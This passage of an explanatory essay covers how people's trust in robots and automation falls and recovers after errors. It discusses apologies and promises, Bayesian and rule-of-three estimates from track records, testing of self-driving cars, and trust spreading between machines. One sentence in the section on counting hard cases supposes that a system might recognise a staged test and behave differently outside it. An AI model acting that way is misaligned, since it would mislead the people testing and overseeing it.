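First impressions alone do not explain the difference between these results and the robot arm's quick recovery, because many participants saw that arm fail in their first video. However, they saw only one failure, while users of the colour aid saw dozens. Someone who has received bad advice for a long time needs to see many successes to outweigh it. Recovery in the X-ray task started from a better position, since participants saw perfect advice before any errors.

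The changes also differed in how easy they were to notice. In the two follow-up colour experiments, reliability rose in steps of ten percentage points, so after 50 trials an aid that had been right six times in ten was right seven times in ten. People could easily miss that improvement, whereas they could see whether the robot arm had put the bottle in the bin.

Participants could also see how the arm had failed. Perceived reliability fell by 3.40 points when the arm pushed the bottle instead of gripping it, by 2.46 when it froze, and by only 0.67 when it threw away a stapler instead of the bottle. One participant said of the stapler run that the robot was clearly capable of the movement but might not pick the right item. When the arm threw away a reusable thermos, perceived reliability did not fall at all, and 42% of viewers counted the run as a success. These differences are suggestive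 at best, because they were no longer statistically significant after Violette and colleagues corrected for testing several hypotheses. Still, someone who gets a wrong colour recommendation has no comparable way to see what went wrong or whether the cause has gone away.

Perhaps most important, people in the betting task could watch the robot without relying on it. Those who bet on the coin still saw the robot's next attempt and learned from it.

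### What apologies and promises add

Most research on trust repair has tested short statements that a robot makes after a mistake. An apology expresses regret, a denial rejects blame, an explanation gives a reason, and a promise commits the robot to doing better. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) compared all four. The study had 240 participants, according to the University of Michigan. In a virtual warehouse, a robot fetched boxes and the participant checked their serial numbers. The robot made three errors with each participant and used the same kind of statement after each one.

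None of the four fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, restoring people's belief in the robot's benevolence (that it meant well) but not in its ability or integrity. Denials did worst, which is unsurprising if, as in the related experiments, the robot insisted it had picked the correct box just after the person had read the wrong number on it.

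Esterwood (2023) points out in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* that this experiment measured trustworthiness only once, so it cannot show the effect of each statement after each error. Two related experiments measured trust before and after every error, with the errors at boxes 3, 6 and 9 out of 10. The earlier one, *Having the Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022), tested the same four strategies on 100 people. According to Esterwood's summary, the statements affected trust significantly only after the second error. The effect of promises depended most on how much a person liked the idea of working with robots.

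*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) describes the later experiment, which tested apologies, denials and promises with 400 participants. Some participants had a robot that stayed silent after its errors, and others had one that made no errors. Trust again changed more favourably at the second error than at the first. The change at the third error did not differ detectably from the change at the first. Letting the effect of each statement vary from error to error did not improve the statistical model's fit, so the results do not rank the strategies at each error. The two experiments do not show the steady decline one might expect when such statements are repeated.

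Esterwood and Robert found that apologies worked better for people who had earlier rated the robot as more capable of feelings, which they attribute to apparent sincerity. Denials showed a similar pattern, but it did not differ reliably from the pattern for a robot that stayed silent. The effect of promises did not depend on whether people thought the robot could feel. Designers could exploit the finding about apologies by making robots seem more emotional, but Esterwood and Robert warn that this may be deceptive.

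The title of *Three Strikes* suggests a limit on forgiveness, and Robert draws that conclusion in the university's account of the experiment. But the robot got three boxes in ten wrong and never improved, so a full recovery of trust would have been overtrust. Trust also had little time to recover. *When Robots Say No* (2025) objects that in Esterwood and Robert's tests with repeated errors, the next error may have come before trust could return. The errors in *Three Strikes* came at boxes 3, 6 and 9, so participants saw only two correct boxes between errors. Two successes were enough for the robot arm to regain its reputation, but that experiment ended there.

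A meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert, described in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025), combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compared attempts to repair trust with no attempt. The attempts had a statistically significant effect, but Esterwood described it as "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations did best. Individual studies conflict, so the average may hide large differences. Of the seven studies reviewed in *Having the Right Attitude*, three found that apologies repaired trust, three found no difference and one found that they reduced it.

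Part of the reason may be that a statement repairs trust only if it fits the failure. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, in *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), found that explaining an error repaired perceptions of a partner's ability, benevolence and integrity. When the partner had let the participant down by choice, an explanation repaired only perceived ability. These results did not differ between human and robot partners. Promises carry a separate risk, since *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a proposal for robots that use a language model to guide their repairs, cites evidence that a broken promise damages trust more than simpler repairs do. *Three Strikes* found no such greater loss of trust, although its robot broke its promise twice.

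Repairs that offer more than a stock phrase may work better. In an experiment with repeated failures, *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective strategy, increasing both trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) found that people rated robots higher when the robots showed awareness of their failures, particularly failures of grasping and planning. The higher ratings may be partly deserved, because a robot that can detect its own errors can stop or ask for help.

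A language model with fixed parameters can apologise for an error in one conversation and repeat it in the next. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) proposes a framework for how chatbots should recover from errors. It cites findings that missing explanations can damage trust, that blunt refusals reduce satisfaction, and that poor recovery leads some users to abandon the interaction. Users who leave won't see later answers that might have restored their trust.

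### How disuse keeps trust low

People who stop using a machine usually stop learning about it. In the running-totals model, one failure cuts the trust of someone who starts with totals of 6 and 4 to 0.46. If they keep using the machine, two successes raise their trust to 0.53 and five raise it to 0.61. But if they use it only while their trust is above 0.50, they stop after that first failure, see no later successes, and stay at 0.46 however good the machine becomes. Someone with ten times as much experience would stay above 0.50 after the same failure and keep using the machine. A machine is therefore most likely to lose users permanently if it fails early, before they have much experience of it.

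Too much trust in a machine is easier to correct than too little, at least when failures are visible. People who rely too much on a bad machine keep seeing it fail, whereas people who distrust a good one use it less and so have fewer chances to learn that it works. A group of users could therefore end up trusting a machine too little even if each of them reacted sensibly to what they saw.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that an apology only partly repaired trust, and that people became less willing to give the robot work after as few as two errors. In a University of Michigan release reprinted by the World Economic Forum (2023), Esterwood says that a robot that has learned from its mistakes may never get the opportunity to do better. Robert adds, in the university's own version, that workers may bypass the robot, and that their own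 performance may then suffer.

Distrust can also make the machine's later record worse. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (2023), 54 people played a game in which they moved boxes out of a house with a virtual robot. Some boxes were so heavy that the person and the robot had to carry them together. After the robot failed, participants trusted it less and also became less trustworthy partners to it. If people hold back their help on a shared task, the machine will probably fail more often, and they may see those failures as confirming their doubts.

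The most direct remedy is to fix the fault before asking people to trust the machine again, as Esterwood advises. Rittenberg and colleagues similarly conclude that people should start using new automation only once it is reliable enough. Selling a machine under a new name to escape its bad record hides the evidence without improving the machine.

After a machine has lost trust, its users need a way to watch it work without depending on it. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions* suggests that after repeated errors a robot should automatically switch to a mode in which it asks a person to confirm its actions. The person stays in control and sees how often the robot was right. In the factory, a crew that had stopped using the new robot could carry parts by hand for a week while the robot drove the same route empty. The crew would see whether it stopped for people and kept clear of the shelves,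 but not how well it brakes with a heavy load.

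## How much should a track record count?

A failure should usually count for more than a success. Good machines seldom fail, so a failure is strong evidence against a machine, and the rarer failures should be, the more each one should count. In the picture experiment, where the aid was often wrong, one failure lowered trust about as much as three successes raised it. For a robot that should fail only once in a thousand tasks, it can be reasonable to let one failure cancel nearly eighty successes. Each success is then such weak evidence that even a spotless record proves little about rare harms.

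### Telling a good robot from a bad one

Suppose a crew knows that its new robot is either a good one, which fails once in 1,000 tasks, or a bad one, which fails once in 20. Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence. To apply it, the crew multiplies the odds that the robot is good by a ratio, namely the probability of what they saw if the robot is good, divided by its probability if the robot is bad:

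- Success: 0.999 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05
- Failure: 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02

Each success raises the odds by about 5% and each failure divides them by 50, so it takes about 78 successes to make up for one failure.

If the crew starts at even odds, 100 successes in a row bring the odds that the robot is good to about 153 to 1, a probability of 99.3%. One failure cuts that to about 75%, and a second cuts it to about 6%. The robot has then done 100 of 102 tasks correctly, but the crew should be fairly sure it is a bad one.

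For other failure rates, where g is the good machine's rate and b the bad machine's, the number of successes that one failure cancels is:

ln(b/g) / ln((1 − g)/(1 − b))

With failure rates of 10% and 30%, like those of the aids in the laboratory, it takes about 4.4 successes to offset one failure. By this standard, participants who let one failure offset three successes were not overreacting. The comparison is rough, because trust ratings don't measure odds.

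The calculation also holds only for failures that are 50 times as likely with a bad robot as with a good one. If a pallet juts so far into the aisle that any robot would clip it, the ratio is 1, and the collision is not evidence of which kind of robot the crew has. A crew that blames the pallet may be right, or may be excusing a robot they like. They can find out by checking how often other robots get past pallets stacked the same way.

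Real machines vary in reliability more than the two kinds assumed here, and this can mislead the crew. A robot that fails once in 100 tasks fails ten times as often as the good kind. But the odds that a robot is the good kind rise on average if it fails less often than about once in 79 tasks, so the crew would eventually mistake this one for a good one.

### Estimating the failure rate

Instead of choosing between two rates, the crew can consider every rate from 0 to 1. The usual way to do this, the Beta-Bernoulli model, treats each task as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of failure, and describes the uncertainty about that chance with a beta distribution. If the crew starts by treating every rate as equally likely (a uniform prior), then after k failures in n tasks the expected failure rate is:

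(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a robot will fail on its next attempt as (failures + 1)/(attempts + 2). After 100 successes and no failures, the estimate is 1/102, or just under 1%. One failure raises it to 2/103, almost double. The robot then needs 101 more successes to bring the estimate back down to 2/204, which equals 1/102. In general, a first failure after n successes takes n + 1 more to make up, so a robot with a longer record needs more successes to recover. A robot that had 10 successes needs 11 more, and one that had 1,000 needs 1,001.

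This is compatible with the inertia of trust in the drinking-glass experiment, where a failure lowered trust less the longer people had used a monitor. As the record grows, a failure raises the expected failure rate by fewer percentage points. A failure after 10 successes raises it from 8.3% to 15.4%, while a failure after 1,000 raises it only from 0.1% to 0.2%. The second change would be too small to notice on a trust scale from 0 to 100, even though the crew should now expect twice as many accidents.

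Whether that doubling should change what the crew does depends on how much a failure costs compared with a check. If checking a lift always prevents a failure, it is worthwhile when the cost of a failure, multiplied by its probability, is more than the cost of a check. If a failure costs 80 times as much as a check, the crew can skip the checks after 100 successes, when the expected failure rate is 1/102, but should resume them after one failure raises the rate to 2/103. If a failure costs only 20 times as much, they can skip the checks in both cases, and if it costs 200 times as much, they should have been checking all along.

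Both calculations give an early failure the same weight as a late one, which assumes that the machine stays the same. If someone has updated the software, or the brakes have worn, recent tasks deserve more weight. This may partly explain why participants in the image-classifier experiment gave lower ratings when a severe error came last.

### A similar model of what people report

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) uses a beta distribution to predict people's trust ratings. This is the running-totals model, which has four numbers for each person: the two starting totals, the amount a success adds (ws) and the amount a failure adds (wf).

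Guo and Yang tested their model of trust on 39 people who had spent 100 trials looking for threats in images from four simulated drones, helped by a detector that was right 70% to 90% of the time. The model used each person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth one after that. Its average error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's equation. For most people, the model gave a failure more weight than a success.

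The Beta-Bernoulli model adds one for either event. Extra weight on failures has a lasting effect, because in Guo and Yang's model trust in a machine with reliability r eventually settles at:

r·ws / (r·ws + (1 − r)·wf)

If failures count three times as much as successes, a person's trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75. This underestimates the machine's success rate, and watching it for longer won't correct the error. The extra weight would make more sense if a failure harmed the person more than a success helped them, but then the rating would reflect the stakes as well as the machine's reliability.

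Much of the extra weight given to failures may come from a minority of people. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) fitted the model to 130 people who used a detector that was right only 62% to 70% of the time. The 91 people whose trust followed the model most closely gave successes slightly more weight on average than failures (2.21 against 1.88). Another 25, whom they call disbelievers, gave successes a weight of 0.43 and failures 6.48. The remaining 14 people's trust swung widely. Chung and Yang sorted people partly by how low their trust was, so some difference between the groups was inevitable.

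The disbelievers checked the images themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the largest group, but did not detect threats significantly better. They also scored lower on a second task, which they had to leave each time they checked.

### What a spotless record rules out

An inspector who does not want to assume a prior can ask instead which failure rates would make a clean record surprising. If a machine fails with probability p on each task, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The inspector looks for the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

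(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 successes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, three times the expected rate from the Beta-Bernoulli model.

The bound means that a machine with a failure rate above 3% would have had less than a 5% chance of such a good run. It does not give a 95% probability that the rate is below 3%, because that would require a prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that these two kinds of "confidence" mean radically different things, although people base decisions on both.

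The rule also works with years in place of tasks. Six years without an injury gives an upper bound of 3/6, or one injury every two years. A robot that injured someone every two years on average would still have about a 5% chance of matching the original factory robot's record. The factory robot's crew may well have other reasons to think it safer than that, such as never having had a near miss, but the absence of injuries alone does not show it.

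*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no more deadly. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

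Kalra and Paddock also considered harder questions and less serious outcomes:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
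| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower* | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*With an 80% chance that the test detects the difference.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. By the same method, one death during the test would raise it to about 435 million. The fleet of 100 cars would then have to drive another 160 million miles without a second death, which would take about seven more years.

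Real fleets have begun to approach such distances. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09. The comparison is loose because the human rate covers all kinds of roads and Waymo's cars drive in a few cities.

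Less serious outcomes are easier to judge. The Drive reports a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles. At the rates Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about 95 reported crashes over that distance, enough for a useful comparison, but would cause only about half a death. Cars with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 58% chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

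All these calculations need the number of miles as well as the number of failures, because ten crashes could be a good record or a bad one depending on the distance driven. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS notes that American companies must report their crashes but not their miles.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Software engineers had reached a similar conclusion two decades before Kalra and Paddock. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for civil aircraft equipment. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

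They ask what someone with no prior knowledge should expect of a system that has run for a time t0 without failing. Their answer is that the chance of it running for a further time t is:

t0 / (t0 + t)

When t equals t0, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, engineers would have to watch the system run that long without one, which would take about 114,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, even if engineers could add the copies' hours together.

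Engineers can begin with stronger beliefs about a system's reliability, but then their final confidence comes almost entirely from those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the engineers want an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but they can test it for only a thousand. They essentially have to believe it can run for a million hours before the test begins.

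Finding and repairing faults also becomes slower as software improves. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

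A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. After fixing the cause of a serious failure, engineers therefore need a long new run without failures to show that the repair is safe, and can't just keep adding to the old total of successes.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining testing with other kinds of evidence justifies more confidence, but not dramatically more. If a company has used a development method ten times and every product met its reliability requirement, the formula behind the 1/102 gives an expected chance of 11/12 that the next product will too. A 1/12 chance of missing the requirement is far too high for an airliner. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the software, which may not match the real product or its surroundings.

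*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) returns to the subject and concludes that the basic message still holds. Cheaper computers had made it practical to simulate very long tests, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulation and the program that marked the results were correct. The paper also denies that the earlier work set a fixed limit on the reliability that engineers can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing is feasible.

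### Starting from what engineers already know

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini defending Kalra and Paddock's conclusion. Strigini writes that the conclusion is right if the distance driven without an accident is the only evidence. Developers usually have more evidence, including simulations and checks on the simpler subsystems that bring a car to a safe stop.

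*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) presents a way to use such knowledge without exaggerating it, which Zhao and colleagues extended in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify one, and when a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal. They then use the prior that fits this statement and leads to the least confidence in the car.

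Zhao and colleagues prove that this most pessimistic prior has only two possible failure rates, one for a good car and one for a bad car, like the good and bad robots earlier. If the test produces no failures, the good car's rate only just meets the design goal, and the bad car's rate is barely above the limit that engineers want to demonstrate.

Suppose the limit is the human fatality rate and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. Their theorem then gives these distances:

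| Confidence before road testing that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is within the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Engineers who start at 50% need about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated, while those who start at 90% need a quarter as many. But those who start at 90% can lose this advantage if there is a single death during the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest one death in 10^15 miles as an example of the lowest rate any car could achieve, because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. With that figure, one death raises the distance these engineers need from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, far more than the 435 million that the method without a prior requires.

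The jump is so large because some cars that meet the goal almost never kill anyone. In the most pessimistic case, every car that meets the goal is this safe, so a death is overwhelming evidence that the car being tested does not meet it. Prior confidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed when nothing goes wrong, but it does little to limit the effect of a death.

The savings in testing also depend on whether the prior confidence is justified. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible level. But Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects evidence on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. Without such evidence, an engineer can't easily justify starting at 90% confidence rather than 50%.

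The method also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that each mile is independent of the others, and neither is quite true. A thousand lifts of the same box in the same aisle provide less evidence than a thousand independent tests, because whatever lets the robot succeed once will probably let it succeed again. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the independence assumption by assigning a separate, unknown probability of failure to runs that follow a failure.

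Software updates break the assumption of a constant rate. *Safety Case Templates* holds that testing supports a claim only about the version tested. A general trend towards fewer problems is not enough, because a particular update can make things worse. Zhao, Robu and Flynn studied such a trend in 51 months of Waymo's road tests, using the rate at which human drivers took over from the software. They recommend using their forecasts to plan further tests, but warn against basing safety decisions on them.

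### What a record leaves out

Some harms are too rare to have appeared yet. A robot that would crush somebody once in 50 years on average has an 89% chance of crushing nobody in six years. The crew may have seen dozens of small scrapes and learned to predict them well, but they could not work out from those how likely the robot is to kill. They need a separate estimate for each kind of harm, and the estimates for the worst kinds will be the least certain.

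A long record can also consist almost entirely of easy cases. Suppose somebody steps out from behind a stack of pallets on one lift in 1,000, and the robot hits them one time in ten. This is a serious fault, but the robot still has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 lifts without hitting anyone. If temporary workers crowd the aisles in December and somebody steps out on one lift in 20, collisions rise from one in 10,000 lifts to one in 200, although the robot hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software in general. Its reliability always depends on the environment it is used in, and they knew of no way to use a record from one environment to predict reliability in another.

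The crew would learn more by counting the hard cases separately. They would need to see about 30 people step out without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the robot hits fewer than one in ten of them. That would take around 30,000 ordinary lifts, but engineers could stage the encounters with a dummy in a day or two. However, a system that can recognise a staged test may behave differently outside it.

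## Do people extend their trust in one machine to others like it?

When one machine makes mistakes, people tend to trust the machines beside it less. They also expect an error by one AI system to recur in others more than they expect one person's error to recur in other people. One machine's success can raise trust in a different machine, though researchers have tested this less. None of these experiments seems to have told participants that one machine was an exact copy of another, so they provide only indirect evidence about trust in copied robots.

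Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describe a driver whose adaptive cruise control performs badly. The driver's trust is component-specific if the driver loses trust only in the cruise control, and system-wide if the driver also loses trust in the car's other automated systems. The same distinction applies to several units of one type. If the copied robot clips a shelf and the crew in the first building starts keeping its distance from the original, that crew's trust is system-wide.

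### Machines that work side by side

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people do a tracking task that simulated a drone flight while they monitored two gauges. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants combined their experience with both aids into a single impression of how reliable the whole system was, rather than judging each aid separately.

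With only two aids, the worse one makes up half the system, so it could easily affect people's impression of the whole. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes two later experiments with more aids. Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges, with three perfect aids for each imperfect one. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) used eight gauges, and the imperfect aid was right 70% of the time. Participants in both experiments still treated the aids as a group. Those in the four-gauge experiment had no second task, so being busy cannot be the only reason people do this. False alarms produced a stronger effect than missed faults.

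Researchers call the loss of trust in the good machines the pull-down effect. But if people form one impression of the whole group, they should also trust the bad machine more than its record justifies. Suppose an operator uses four drones equally often, three that are always right and one that is right 70% of the time. Together they are right 92.5% of the time. If each failure counts as much as three successes, the running-totals model predicts that trust in all four will settle at about 0.80. If the operator judged each drone separately, trust would approach 1 for the good drones and settle at about 0.44 for the bad one. Judging them as a group would therefore lead the operator to waste time checking the good drones and miss more of the bad one's errors.

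*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports an experiment much like this example. In a computer simulation, 161 students supervised four drones that flew to targets, which software labelled as enemies or friends. Students could accept each label or look at a photograph of the target for up to 2.5 seconds. All four drones were always right for some students, while for others one of the four was right only 70% of the time. Some students also learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response.

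Students who had an inaccurate drone but no feedback gave all four drones similar trust ratings and checked them about equally often. Those who had feedback trusted the inaccurate drone less than the others but did not perform better. Shaw interprets the similar ratings as system-wide trust. The ratings may also have been similar because students had not worked out which drone was making the mistakes. Without feedback, they could find out only by opening the photographs, judging the targets themselves and remembering which drone had been wrong.

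*Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) avoids this problem. The study also used four simulated drones, and found a pull-down effect among participants who had information about the drones' performance. When one drone was inaccurate, these participants rated the others as less trustworthy, even though the others were always right. The participants also checked more images, spent longer on them and made more mistakes.

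The two accounts seem to conflict on whether information helps, but they may rest on different comparisons. Informed people can trust the bad drone less than the other three and still trust those three less than they would if all four worked. In that case, information would reduce system-wide trust without eliminating it. The accounts may not be independent evidence, because Shaw worked on both and the set-ups are very similar.

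Experienced operators may be better at judging each machine separately. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues put 13 fighter pilots in an immersive cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones, and in four of the scenarios one drone made errors. The pilots watched for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. A faulty drone did not significantly reduce their trust in the reliable ones.

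The task may explain this result as much as the pilots' expertise does. The pilots had to identify the drone that misbehaved, so they knew which one to distrust, unlike Shaw's uninformed students. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could also have missed a moderate pull-down effect, and Lyons says it needs replication. The researchers also gave the drones different kinds of names and suggested that they had different capabilities, to see whether this would help the pilots judge them separately, but it made no significant difference.

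The factory crews resemble the pilots in some ways and the students in others. The original crew knows its robot well and would notice if it took a corner badly. But if the owner tells the crew only that "one of the robots" hurt somebody last month, the crew can't know which unit to avoid.

### Machines that share a vehicle and an owner

Distrust can also spread between machines that do different jobs. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. The pilot explained that the automation controlling the masks had failed and that there was no emergency. Participants then rated their trust in that automation and in the autopilot, wing flaps, landing gear and seat video monitor, from −3 to +3. A comparison group rated the same devices after imagining a flight without a failure. In a second study, 120 people imagined a rental car with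 or without a faulty low-fuel warning, then rated their trust in the warning light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes.

Rice and colleagues report that, in both scenarios, people lost trust in the working devices as well as the one that had failed. Their main statistical test combines all five devices, so it does not show how much of the loss was in the four that worked. The loss clearly differed between devices. People who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust in the working devices, and this feeling accounted for 21% of the variation in that loss for the aeroplane and 18% for the car. Age, gender, income and experience of flying or driving did not help predict the loss.

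After a false alarm from the oxygen masks, a passenger might trust the landing gear less because the same airline maintains both, even though the alarm is little evidence about the landing gear's design. In such cases, people may be losing trust in those who maintain the machines. If one robot has an accident, people could lose trust in its owner's other copies for the same reason, even if the accident had nothing to do with their software. New owners who maintain a copy themselves might worry less about an accident at somebody else's factory.

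### One identity in several bodies

In the experiments with gauges and drones, participants usually judged machines they had used themselves. Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-device trust transfer*, tested whether watching one device succeed would raise people's trust in another device they had not yet seen at work. They showed 600 people in Japan computer-generated videos. Participants rated their trust in both devices, watched a self-driving car park successfully between traffic cones, and then rated both devices again before the second device had done anything. The second device was a different self-driving vehicle for half of the participants and a drone that would carry luggage through a city for the rest.

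Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they could trust the device and whether it would succeed at its task. Both ratings rose after participants watched the car. Okuoka and colleagues had expected a larger rise for the second vehicle than for the drone, but the type of device made no detectable difference. Participants may therefore have become more optimistic about automated machines in general, or concluded that devices in these videos tend to succeed, rather than reasoning specifically about driving. Nobody watched an unrelated video or a failed parking attempt between the two ratings, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

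The videos also varied whether a cartoon character seemed to operate the devices. Some participants saw no character, some saw a different one for each device, and some saw one character move from the car to the second device. Ratings of whether people could trust the second device rose significantly even when it had its own character, although the presence and type of character affected the size of the rise. The characters had no detectable effect on how much predictions of success rose. These results support a weaker claim than Okuoka and colleagues' conclusion that giving each device its own character prevented trust from transferring.

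Re-embodiment is when one character or personality moves between robot bodies. Reig and colleagues (2021) studied how people perceive different ways for a group of robots to recover from a failure. They found that re-embodiment can make trust more resilient, according to Bejarano and Williams's summary in *A Gender-Controlled Replication Study on Deconstructed Trustee Theory*. This raises the question of what people trust when they trust a robot, since the personality that takes over can be separate from the body that failed.

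Williams, Ayers and colleagues (2021) proposed Deconstructed Trustee Theory, which holds that people can trust a robot's body and its identity to different degrees. The identity is the character the robot presents, for instance through its name and voice. The theory predicts that trust in the body and the identity can diverge when robots speak through each other's bodies, or when one of them does something blameworthy.

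To test the theory, Williams and colleagues showed 210 people a video of two Astrobees, flying robots that NASA uses aboard the International Space Station. The purple robot was called Bumble and the yellow one Honey. Bumble flew away to work elsewhere while Honey stayed with the viewer. At the end, the yellow robot reported an air leak, which Bumble had either discovered or caused. The yellow robot spoke in Honey's voice in some versions and in Bumble's in others, as if Bumble had temporarily taken over its body. Participants then rated each body and each identity for reliability and capability.

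When Bumble caused the leak, trust in the Bumble identity fell further than trust in the purple body. Participants also considered the yellow body less reliable than the Honey identity. When Bumble spoke through the yellow body, participants were less inclined to see that body as something it made sense to trust, at least when rating its capability.

The names could have affected these results. Bejarano and Williams point out that "Honey" may sound feminine and warm, while "Bumble" may sound masculine and less competent. In their replication with 189 people, they called the robots Andrew and Tyler or Sarah and Lauren, with matching voices. The robots' gender made no meaningful difference, so the researchers combined the two groups for the rest of the analysis.

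The finding about blame replicated. A robot that had caused the leak lost more trust as an identity than as a body, this time for both reliability and capability. The evidence was strong, with Bayes factors of about 100, meaning that the data were about 100 times as likely if the effect was real as if it was not. Two other findings did not replicate. Participants did not generally trust the yellow body less than its identity, and hearing the other robot's voice from that body did not make the body seem a less sensible thing to trust. Hearing that voice did, however, lower trust in both the yellow robot's body and its identity.

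After the purple robot caused the leak, participants in the replication unexpectedly lost trust in the yellow body, which had only reported the leak, regardless of whose voice it used. Bejarano and Williams describe this as a tendency to "shoot the messenger". Another possible explanation, more relevant to copies, is that participants may have suspected the yellow body had the same fault, because the two robots were the same model in different colours. Having a person report the leak while the yellow robot stayed silent would help to distinguish the explanations.

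These experiments suggest that a robot may keep its bad reputation in a new body if people recognise its name and voice. They show less about shared software, because a robot's name and voice can be chosen independently of its program. The factory owner could therefore make the copy seem more or less like the original without changing its program. But if the owner gives the copy the original's name to win over the new crew, they will probably also blame it for the original's accidents.

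### AI systems as a class

People generalise from one AI system to another even when they have no reason to think that the two share a maker, an owner or a name. *Algorithmic Transference*, by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total. In a typical study, participants read a news story about an error in a government decision, such as an incorrect cut in a disabled woman's hours of home care. Some read that an algorithm had made the error, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for another state was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

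People who had read about an algorithm expected more errors from the next algorithm than those who had read about a person expected from the next person. Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference. The averages were 5.32 for algorithms and 4.84 for people in the study on home care, 4.81 and 4.30 in a nationally representative sample, and 5.30 and 4.78 among people who worked or had trained in technology. In a study of 502 people, scoring higher on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms did not reduce the difference.

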